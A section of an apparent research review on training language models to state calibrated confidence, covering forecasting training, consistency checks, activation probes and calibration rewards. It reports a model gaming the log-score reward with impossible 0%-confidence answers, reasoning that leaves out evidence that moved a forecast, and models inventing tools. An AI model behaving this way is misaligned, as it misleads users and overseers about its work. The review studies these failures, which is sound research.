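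They measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could be certain of making from it. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. A trader can change each forecast, and earns ln(q/p) dollars for a change that moves the probability of what actually happens from p to q. The trader makes the largest certain profit by changing the forecasts to 44.95% and 55.05%, which add up to 100%.

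| | Earned on "will win" | Earned on "won't win" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party wins | −0.106 | +0.117 | about +0.01 |
| The party doesn't win | +0.096 | −0.086 | about +0.01 |

The trader makes about one cent either way. For a forecast p that the event happens and a forecast q that it doesn't, the certain profit is

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failed check. An error of the same size produces a larger violation when the forecasts are near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite add up to ten points less than 100%, and the violation is 0.057. A second measure, called the frequentist measure, estimates how far the forecasts are from those of someone who simulates the world many times and counts the results.

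Even good reasoning models often contradict themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs that Paleka and colleagues made from questions on forecasting sites.

Chandak and colleagues used ten checks to measure the 15% and 4% gains in consistency they found for OpenForecaster-8B. The table gives the average violation on each check before and after forecasting training, and lower is better.

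| Check | What it requires | Before | After | Change | Change on the frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same forecast | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| And | "A and B" fits the forecasts for A and for B | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
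| Or | "A or B" fits the forecasts for A and for B | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| Expected evidence | A equals its average over B and not-B | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Negation | A plus not-A equals 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| Conditional | "A and B" equals A times "B if A" | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
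| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Average | | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

A model that answered 50% and 70% on every negation pair would have a violation of 0.043. After training, the average violation was the same as if the model had answered 50% and 74% on every pair.

Averaging the ten percentage changes instead doesn't explain the larger improvements in the paper's main text (44% and 19%), because it gives only 23% on one measure and 8% on the other. The abstract of *Curating the Future*, the later conference version, still lists consistency among the improvements but gives no figure.

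The training may have pulled OpenForecaster-8B's forecasts on these questions towards one low number, which could explain the odd result on negation but would not be better reasoning about probability. A model that gave 20% to every question would pass the first six checks in the table and fail the other four. On the trading measure, OpenForecaster-8B improved on all of the first six, but among the other four only the "but" check improved much, and negation got worse. The results don't show whether this happened, because they give the size of each contradiction but not whether the two forecasts added up to too much or too little.

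The conditional checks are the most informative about forecasting skill. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between violations of the conditional check and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The correlations for negation were 0.60 and −0.36. So the training did little for the checks that best track accuracy, though it helped a great deal on the "and" check, which also correlates fairly well with the Brier score (0.68 and 0.54).

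Some of these correlations exist because stronger models are better at both things. When Paleka and colleagues directly made a model more consistent, its forecasts didn't reliably improve. For example, their system asked GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, then replaced the forecast with the trader's corrected one. This reduced the kind of contradiction it targeted, especially when they repeated the process, but it didn't reliably reduce violations of other probability rules.

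### Three explanations during training

Chandak and colleagues also compare the model's explanations on three questions at the start of training and after 400 and 800 of roughly 1,300 steps. On the question about a new US tariff, the model only learned to hedge. At first it considered only South Korea a good fit. By step 800 it listed several possible targets, including India, the correct answer, but it chose China because the articles mentioned China most often.

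On the question about Harvard's visitor records, the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one after picking up a clue in the question's background.

On the third question, by contrast, the model got worse with training. The question asked which Australian state besides New South Wales a "second surge" of rain and wind would affect, and the correct answer was Victoria. The original model answered Victoria with about 85% confidence. After 400 training steps it still answered Victoria, but with 60% confidence. Its explanation discussed how the Brier score favors a high probability if the answer is right and a low one if it is wrong, and why the model should therefore be honest about its confidence. After 800 steps it answered Queensland, also with 60% confidence, relying on an article that mentioned both eastern Victoria and south-east Queensland.

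The model may not have learned to discuss the Brier score from being scored. The prompts in Chandak and colleagues' public dataset already include an explanation of the scoring rule, a worked example, and an instruction to maximise the score, which an untrained model could also repeat.

The explanations that Chandak and colleagues published are summaries they asked the model to write after it had finished reasoning, not the reasoning itself. A model that had learned only to state lower confidence might still write a summary that lists alternatives and doubts, since people usually justify low confidence that way.

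### What the activations reveal about confidence

Sarfati and colleagues looked beyond the models' written text. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Eternis, which built the forecasting models they studied. Silico, Goodfire's AI agent platform, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the designs, code and findings. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, but the results are unflattering to the forecasting model.

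The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, and OpenForecaster-8B both started from Qwen3-8B and trained on the same question set. Sarfati and colleagues describe the training only as reinforcement learning with outcomes that a computer can check, so the exact reward is unclear. If the reward counted only right answers, some overconfidence would be expected.

On 296 test questions, the trained model was right about 37% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 50%. These figures barely changed over most of the range of temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The stated confidence was still useful, with an ordinary Brier score of 0.190, compared with about 0.233 for stating 37% every time (lower is better). But the model was far too confident when its stated confidence was high. Answers at 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and answers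 at 75% were right 44% of the time. Below 50%, the model was close to calibrated.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. Each probe learned to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The researchers tried all 36 of the model's layers, three ways of combining activations across the text, and seven points from the start of the reasoning to the end. They ran the same kind of test on two models from another family, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they had not trained to forecast.

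| Model and questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 | not given | not given |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.587 | not given |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, main test | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
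| GLM-4.5-Air, main test | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

In the forecasting-trained model, the probe halved the calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did. The stated confidence therefore ranked the answers about as well as the probe, but its values were on the wrong scale, as with Inflated in the first example of this report. A table that converts 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would remove much of the error without access to the activations. Sarfati and colleagues didn't compare the probe with such a correction on forecasting questions. They did on mathematics, with a model trained to state its confidence, and the corrected confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

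They also chose the main probe by scoring a grid of 756 combinations on the test questions. This probably overstates the probe's performance, although nearby layers gave similar results and the probe kept its advantage on the two new news sources.

The Al Jazeera result is the most worrying one for transfer. The questions had the familiar form, but the model's ECE nearly doubled and its AUROC fell to 0.587, not far above chance. Calibration stayed about the same on Sky Sports questions, so a change of source doesn't always hurt it. The Al Jazeera questions come from late 2025 and early 2026, up to a year after the training questions end, and the early 2026 set has almost no news passages. Either could explain the fall. Chandak and colleagues found that their own model's forecasts got steadily worse between May and August 2025, as events moved further from its training. Without figures for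 the original Qwen3-8B on the same questions, it isn't clear whether forecasting training helped on Al Jazeera at all. But if stated confidence can become much less informative on later news questions, we can't assume it will be reliable on chemistry.

### What the models knew before training

The two GLM models were much more overconfident than Eternis-Forecaster, but probes on their activations separated right from wrong answers about as well as probes on Eternis-Forecaster's activations did. So even without forecasting training, a model can have information about whether its forecasts will be right. The GLM models didn't use that information well when they stated their confidence.

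Some of this advantage might be an artefact, because the GLM models sometimes drafted an answer or a probability in their reasoning, where the probe had access to it. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's AUROC on GLM-4.5-Air was still 0.11 higher than that of the stated confidence, with a margin of error of about 0.04. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 responses remained, and the advantage of 0.055 could have been due to chance.

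Mathematics gives more direct evidence, because the researchers tested the original Qwen3-8B, the model both 8B forecasters were built from. It answered 145 competition problems four times each. A probe trained on other mathematics questions had an AUROC of 0.894, while the probabilities the model gave to its own words, a common substitute for stated confidence, had an AUROC of 0.752. Qwen3-8B therefore already contained a strong signal of whether its mathematics answers were correct, and training it to express this signal could improve its stated confidence without teaching it any mathematics.

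Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The probe clearly outperformed stated confidence in the GLM models but had no lead in the forecasting-trained Eternis-Forecaster. This fits an encouraging explanation, in which forecasting training teaches a model to report its existing internal estimate more faithfully.

But these are different models, and the GLM tests used prompts with more relevant news passages. The same pattern could appear if Qwen3-8B had reported its uncertainty well from the start, at least in ranking its answers. Sarfati and colleagues list Qwen3-8B among their comparison models but give no probe results for it on forecasting questions, so their study can't show what the training changed inside the model. With a probe on each of the two models and the same questions, the possible results would be fairly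 easy to read:

- If the stated AUROC rose and the probe's stayed the same, the model learned to report what it knew.
- If both rose, it gained new information about which answers were right.
- If neither rose and only the ECE fell, it learned to state lower numbers.

A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Since there was no answer yet, the probe was probably detecting how hard the question was. News passages make difficulty easier to detect. Eternis-Forecaster got 86% to 94% of questions right when the passages mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't. So the model may well base its confidence on whether the passages contain a likely answer, which wouldn't help on an exam question.

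### Forecasts made without reasoning

If the model's chance of being right can mostly be determined before it reasons, its reasoning may not matter much. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by inserting an empty reasoning section into its response, which forced it to answer immediately. For each question, they compared ten forced answers with ten normal ones.

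The forced answer matched the model's most common normal answer on 67% of questions in the main test, 64% of Al Jazeera questions from late 2025, and 56% of those from early 2026. Stated confidence hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions on the main test. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test and by less on the Al Jazeera questions.

Reasoning mostly made the model settle on the answer it already preferred, raising the probability of the leading candidate on about two thirds of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. A simple rule that lets the model skip reasoning when one candidate is far ahead reduced the text it had to generate by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

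Removing the reasoning from Eternis-Forecaster 32B left its confidence almost unchanged. This is evidence against one way that calibration might carry over to other tasks, Damani and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning about uncertainty lets a model reconsider its confidence.

It also suggests that forecasting is poor practice for reasoning in general. If the model's answer is mostly fixed once it has read the question and the news, the reward mainly changes how it reads them. That would help little in mathematics, where a model usually has to work through the steps to get a hard problem right.

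However, the researchers didn't run this test on the 32B model before its forecasting training, so they don't know whether reasoning mattered more then. The model may have learned good forecasting habits by reasoning and then no longer needed to write the reasoning out. In that case, reasoning would have contributed to the training even though removing it later did little harm. The available evidence also matters, because reasoning may not help when no passage supports the right answer.

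### Evidence that the reasoning leaves out

A forecast can also depend on evidence that the written reasoning doesn't reflect. Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions with news passages, removed one article at a time, and asked the 8B model again. In 460 of the 1,303 comparisons, the average probability changed by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did when they reran the original prompt. Across all the comparisons, the correlation between the change in probability and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

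These numbers probably overstate the problem. The researchers averaged the probability over only three responses per prompt, so a change of five points can happen by chance. If single responses varied by about ten points, two averages would typically differ by about eight points even if nothing had been removed. In those cases there would be no influence for the reasoning to leave out. Their measure of change in the reasoning is also crude. It compares overlapping words and sequences of characters, so a short added phrase that changed the argument might barely affect the result.

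In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the article was added to the forecasting model's prompt. The model usually cited the fake article when it influenced the forecast. It changed its forecast in the direction of the article and cited it on 81% of questions, and changed its forecast without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but did not move its forecast toward it.

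The model was transparent but very easy to mislead. Sarfati and colleagues note that it treats any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. That counts against the idea that forecasting training teaches a model to weigh evidence well. The training passages were real news articles that were usually reliable, so training did little to teach the model to doubt them. Again there is no comparison with the original model, which might have been just as easy to mislead, or easier.

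A probe tracked these changes better than the written reasoning did. When the researchers changed a prompt, the change in the probe's estimate correctly predicted whether the stated probability would rise or fall in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change. The researchers overstate this result when they call the probe a lie detector. Wang and colleagues define a lie as stating something the model believes to be false, and a model that leaves out an article hasn't done that. The probe and the stated probability also come from the same internal activations, so one would expect them to move together. Developers can still use the probe to notice when something in the prompt mattered but the explanation doesn't mention it.

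### Reasoning that confirms the first guess

In the forced-answer test, reasoning tended to strengthen whichever answer the model already favoured. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures the same tendency in general models and links it to worse forecasts.

Their measure rests on a rule about rational belief. If a forecaster is at 70% and knows that more thought usually takes it to 80%, it should already be at 80%. A good forecaster will change its mind, but it shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. In symbols, where b is the current belief and Δb is the next change in it,

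E[Δb | b] = 0

He and colleagues check this by fitting a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

Δb = score × b + constant + error

A score of zero is consistent with the rule. A score of 0.1 means that, whatever the evidence, a belief at 80% tends to rise by about six points more per step of reasoning than a belief at 20%.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with three instructions. The models answered forecasting questions, argued about opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted which papers a machine learning conference would accept. To measure belief, a second model read the reasoning and rated how strongly each part supported the claim, from 0 to 1. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for opinions.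 Asking the models to think critically had little effect on the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none.

On forecasting questions, the setups with larger scores also had worse Brier scores. Chain-of-thought forecasts were slightly better than answering 50% every time when the score was near zero, and worse when it was 0.04. He and colleagues say they didn't establish this link for paper acceptance, which they attribute to noisy reviewer decisions.

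A positive score doesn't prove that a model is biased towards its first guess. Reasoning often begins with cautious wording and ends with a firm conclusion, so the second model might rate the early beliefs as weaker than they were. That would give a positive score even if the final beliefs were reasonable. The score's link with worse forecasts makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the link is only a correlation. He and colleagues at one point call it causal, but they didn't change a model's score while keeping everything else fixed.

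He and colleagues also compared existing models rather than training any, so their results can't show that practice at forecasting reduces the tendency, let alone that a reduction would carry over to opinions or paper reviews. Their closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. R1 had further reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and code. With chain-of-thought reasoning, R1's score was closer to zero in all nine combinations of question type and instruction. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning on other tasks can make belief changes less predictable, because the two models differ in other ways and He and colleagues didn't study this kind of training systematically.

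They did choose tasks that would suit such a test. The measure doesn't require known answers, so researchers could use it to score a model's reasoning about r/ChangeMyView arguments, which have no outcome to predict, before and after forecasting training. If the score moved towards zero, the training would have changed how the model reasons about a task it wasn't trained on, not just the confidence it states.

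## Calibration training on tasks other than forecasting

Researchers have also trained models to state their confidence on questions with known answers from arithmetic, trivia, exams and competition maths, then tested them on other material. If this training transfers as well as forecasting training does, the benefit probably comes from scoring the model's confidence, and future events are useful mainly as a source of fresh questions.

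### Early tests on arithmetic and long answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. For each type of question, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that percentage as the target confidence. They kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so only its confidence could change.

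They then tested the model on two sets of unfamiliar questions. One had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and the other had multiplication and division questions with a single right answer. The baseline in the table gives every question the same confidence, the number that would have scored best on the training questions. All scores are percentages, and lower is better.

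| Test questions | Measure | Trained GPT-3 | Fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 16.4 | 31.1 |
| | Brier score | 22.0 | 34.1 |
| Multiplication and division | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| | Brier score | 15.5 | 15.3 |

GPT-3's typical accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so a fixed confidence chosen on the training questions was far too low for the latter. The trained model was also underconfident on them, but it raised its confidence enough to halve the gap between confidence and accuracy. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the fixed confidence on the Brier score and much worse on calibration. Lin and colleagues conclude that the training generalised reasonably well to both sets, which is generous for multiplication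 and division.

They also wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but that imitation was easier to run through OpenAI's interface. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used such a rule to train Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with a confidence attached to each claim.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" turned questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, into requests for a paragraph on the topic. Llama 2 wrote many paragraphs for each request, and another model summarised them, basing the confidence in each claim on how often it appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs named the same band, the summary gave that answer about 90% confidence. Llama 2 first learned to imitate these summaries, then was trained with reinforcement learning. In this stage, a reader model used each paragraph Llama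 2 wrote to put probabilities on possible answers to the original trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. A deliberately false claim can't raise that reward, since only the right answer's probability counts.

Band and colleagues tested the trained model on Jeopardy questions, science exam questions and biomedical questions written by experts. Readers of its paragraphs gave better-calibrated answers than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only to be factually correct, and their answers were at least as accurate. The improvement in calibration also held when the model wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it had never trained on. Claude 2 checked each claim in the biographies against Wikipedia.

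One biography was of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer. The model trained for factual accuracy gave his year of birth and his employers without qualification. The calibrated model gave a 75% chance that he had been chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and labelled as "certain" the claim that he "had a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars". That last claim is so vague that it is unlikely to be wrong. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their calibrated models make more of these less precise claims, and that this helps their accuracy.

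### Calibration rewards on ordinary questions

Damani and colleagues used the reward closest to the one in forecasting training, the free-form Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Every prompt had eight paragraphs. A third of the prompts included both of the needed paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither. This resembles forecasting from news articles, which may or may not contain a useful clue, except that the answers were already settled.

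The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in it. Damani and colleagues then tested it on six benchmarks it had not trained on: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, two sets of maths problems, common-sense questions, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They repeated the experiment with two other models. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems and tested it on five other benchmarks. The table gives averages over the benchmarks the models had not trained on.

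| Model and training questions | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotPotQA | Untrained | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | Free-form Brier | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotPotQA | Untrained | 47.8% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| | Right answers only | 50.8% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| | Free-form Brier | 49.3% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotPotQA | Untrained | 62.8% | 0.59 | 0.28 |
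| | Right answers only | 65.5% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| | Free-form Brier | 65.6% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Untrained | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| | Right answers only | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | Free-form Brier | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The AUROC rose in all four experiments, so the models had become better at telling which of their answers were wrong on subjects they hadn't practised, and hadn't only learned to state lower numbers. The Brier score also supports this: after training on HotPotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had an ordinary Brier score of 0.21 on the six benchmarks (lower is better), whereas stating 56.2% for every answer would have scored 0.246.

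Calibration was still much worse outside the training dataset. The ECE was 0.03 on HotPotQA and 0.21 on the other benchmarks, where the model's confidence was typically about 20 points off. The trained models also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be right.

Accuracy on the new benchmarks rose slightly in every case, but the gains were no larger than those from rewarding right answers alone, except for Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA. The calibration reward therefore improved the models' judgment of their answers more than it improved the answers themselves.

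To test how much writing about uncertainty helps, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip its uncertainty analysis and give only its reasoning, answer and confidence. Its ECE on the six benchmarks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. They also asked the model trained only to answer correctly to write the same kind of analysis, and its ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis helps, but most of the improvement came from the reward.

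In another variant, the model was trained first to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 and then on maths with the calibration reward. Its ECE on the five unfamiliar benchmarks was the lowest of all, at 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, four points below the untrained model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation training made the model lose knowledge.

### Separating the answer from the confidence

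Forecasting training and Damani's method both give one reward to the whole response. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this makes improving accuracy conflict with improving calibration. A model's confident responses are right more often than its hesitant ones, so training that makes right responses more common also makes confident ones more common. If the model is already overconfident, this worsens its calibration. Training that makes confident responses rarer also makes right ones rarer.

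Their method, DCPO, avoids this by training the answer and the confidence estimate separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Reinforcement learning rewards the words before the marker only for a correct answer and the words after it only for an accurate confidence estimate.

The target confidence for each attempt is the average of its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. If four of the eight attempts are right, the target is 75% for a right answer and 25% for a wrong one. The reward falls by the gap between the stated confidence and the target.

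This reward is not a proper scoring rule, although the accompanying proof assumes one. Suppose a model gets a type of question right 70% of the time and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The targets are then about 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Because the reward depends on the absolute rather than squared distance to the target, the model does best by always stating the more common target, 85%, which is 15 points too high. The flaw matters less for a model that can tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

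Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on maths problems and tested it on five sets of competition problems. Average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 60.8%, and average ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.91 on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American competition.

They also trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward and found it nearly as well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.139, but less accurate, at 56.5%. The fairest comparison is with a model that they rewarded only for right answers and asked for its confidence in the same way. That model averaged 57.4% accuracy. Damani's reward gave lower accuracy on the hardest test, AIME 2024 (32.8% against 40.0%), but slightly higher accuracy on the three easier tests.

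That fits the free-form Brier score's weak incentive to improve on hard questions. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so seven points is about two problems. The evidence from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, is stronger. On all five tests, Qwen3-14B scored 2.4 to 6.7 points lower with Damani's reward than with a reward for right answers alone. With DCPO, its scores were within two points of those from the right-answer reward on each test.

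These tests show little about transfer. The maths model was tested only on maths, and a separate programming model only on programming. Sarfati and colleagues used the same method to train the maths model in their probe experiment, but they too tested it only on maths.

DCPO would be harder to use for forecasting. In maths, eight attempts at a problem often give different answers, so the share that are right is a useful estimate of the model's chance of solving it. But eight forecasts of "yes" on the same question are all right or all wrong, so averaging them gives no more information than a single outcome.

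### Whether a model needs to know itself

One explanation for these gains is that training teaches a model to report information it already has about its own answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has special access to that information in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions from the MMLU benchmark they and the other model would get right, without seeing the answers. Neither model predicted its own results more accurately than it predicted the other model's.

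Some of this evidence is weak. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with about 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama3-70B answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked about as well. When the models could see the full answers, Qwen2.5-72B was the better judge of its own answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its wider knowledge of the subjects.

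They then trained Qwen3-8B on records of which answers from eight models or model versions, including itself, were right. It could also judge answers from models not in the records. Its estimates for Qwen3-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own probabilities.

The skill carried over less well to new subject matter. On a different set of questions, the judge ranked answers better than a model trained specifically on that set, but its confidence scores were on the wrong scale. Its ECE matched the specialised model's only after Xiao and colleagues corrected the scores using 5% of the new questions. This suggests that the ability to rank answers carries over more easily than the scale of the confidence scores.

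Damani and colleagues' results suggest the opposite about self-knowledge. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the model that learned from right answers alone. On the six unfamiliar benchmarks, the separate judge's AUROC was 0.58, against 0.68 for the model that learned to answer and judge together. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. But if Xiao and colleagues are right, forecasting training could work much like training on any long record of right and wrong answers, by teaching a model which kinds of answer tend to be wrong.

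### Learning to match a distribution

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) uses "calibration" to mean producing random outcomes at the right frequencies. When rain has a 70% chance and the model is asked many times for a random outcome, a model calibrated in this sense says "rain" in about 70% of its replies, without stating a confidence. A calibrated forecaster that thinks rain has a 70% chance would instead say "70%".

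Language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a random animal, they tend to give the same few answers. Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models, from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean.

They compared two methods. In the simpler one, the model learned to imitate numbers drawn from the distribution, and in the other, it learned the exact probability of each next piece of the number. For example, if the possible outputs are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the model should write 1 as the first digit with 50% probability. After a 1, it should write 0 with 40% probability and 2 with 60%.

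The models were trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others. Some of the test families were closely related to the training ones, but others were quite different, such as a distribution with four separate peaks. For most models, the error fell to between a half and a quarter of its original size, and the two methods did about equally well.

The effect also appeared in ordinary-language requests. On 102 requests such as naming a random city or food, Qwen3-14B gave a distinct answer in 11% of its attempts before training with exact probabilities and 49% after. Variety increased in eight of the 12 models and fell in three, the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for multiple-choice questions with the right answer spread evenly over A, B, C and D, most models did better after training. But some trained models, particularly the small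 ones and GPT-OSS-20B, produced far fewer usable questions.

Training also made many of the models worse at grade-school maths. Baldelli and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next word in these tests, so greater randomness in sampling can't explain the loss. They suggest that practice at giving short answers without reasoning may have weakened the models' habit of working through problems. The same could happen to a model trained to answer yes/no forecasting questions with only a number, though forecasting training usually includes reasoning.

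The experiment shows that training on artificial distributions can change a model's behaviour on very different prompts, but it did not test whether the models' stated confidence improved. Giving more varied answers doesn't make a model better at judging its certainty, and variety is usually a fault on a trivia question with one right answer.

None of these experiments trains a model to revise its beliefs as evidence arrives and then tests that skill on a new subject. A small game in Damani and colleagues' paper comes closest. The model sees up to five draws from five options whose probabilities it doesn't know, then predicts the next draw with a confidence. If every set of probabilities is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives each option

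(1 + times drawn) ÷ (5 + number of draws)

With no draws, each option has a 20% chance. After the draws 1, 1, 0, option 1 has a 3/8 (37.5%) chance. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such games with the free-form Brier score. The trained model predicted the right option 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. They did not test whether it had become better at updating on other kinds of evidence.

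With the log score instead, the model learned to give an impossible answer with 0% confidence in nearly every game. Its ECE and accuracy were both zero, a kind of cheating that the theory allows. The same reward did not cause this behavior on HotPotQA, where the questions were easier.

### Rewarding right answers alone

Training that rewards only right answers, with no reward for calibration, has had mixed effects on calibration. Damani and colleagues found that it made Qwen2.5-7B more overconfident on new benchmarks but barely changed the calibration of OLMo-2-7B or Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues found that, on maths, the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 after training, because the model got more answers right. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.61 to 0.53, which is close to chance, so the model's confidence had become a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

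Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied a different kind of hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or misuses one. They wrote 296 questions that a model can answer only with a particular tool, such as what time it is in a named village, and then withheld the tool. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in another it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that it couldn't help. A second language model judged whether the model had instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

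| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning on tool use, without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning on tool use, with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training on grade-school maths without tools also raised both rates, as did imitating a reasoning model. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step contributes more to the increases than reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned also learned its task much better, so some of the difference may come from how much the training changed the model.

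The effect is also smaller in newer models. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tools, which is about four more requests, and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool.

These results show that a model can become more capable while becoming less likely to report that it can't do something. They don't show that training on right answers produces more false facts, because inventing a tool is different from answering a trivia question wrongly. Yin and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination with instructions, which did little, and with training on pairs of good and bad responses, which worked but also made the model less useful.

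Forecasting training might have some of this problem too, because the extra point for a right answer discourages abstaining. A low stated probability is useful for a doubtful forecast, but a model with no tool to tell the time should not offer a time even at 5% confidence.

### How far each kind of training carried over

For each kind of training, the table shows results on the test least like the training task. The ECEs come from different benchmarks, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

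| Study | Trained on | Farthest test | Calibration there | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Addition and subtraction | Arithmetic questions with several right answers | Average gap of 16.4 points, against 31.1 for a fixed confidence | Answers kept fixed |
| Band and colleagues | Paragraphs on trivia topics | Biographies | Better than a model trained for factual accuracy | Higher, partly because of vaguer claims |
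| Damani and colleagues | Questions with missing evidence | Maths, science and trivia | ECE from 0.40 to 0.21 | From 53.3% to 56.2% |
| Damani and colleagues | Maths | Trivia, science and common sense | ECE from 0.45 to 0.25 | From 47.8% to 50.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Maths | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | ECE from 0.665 to 0.130 | From 18.3% to 28.3% |
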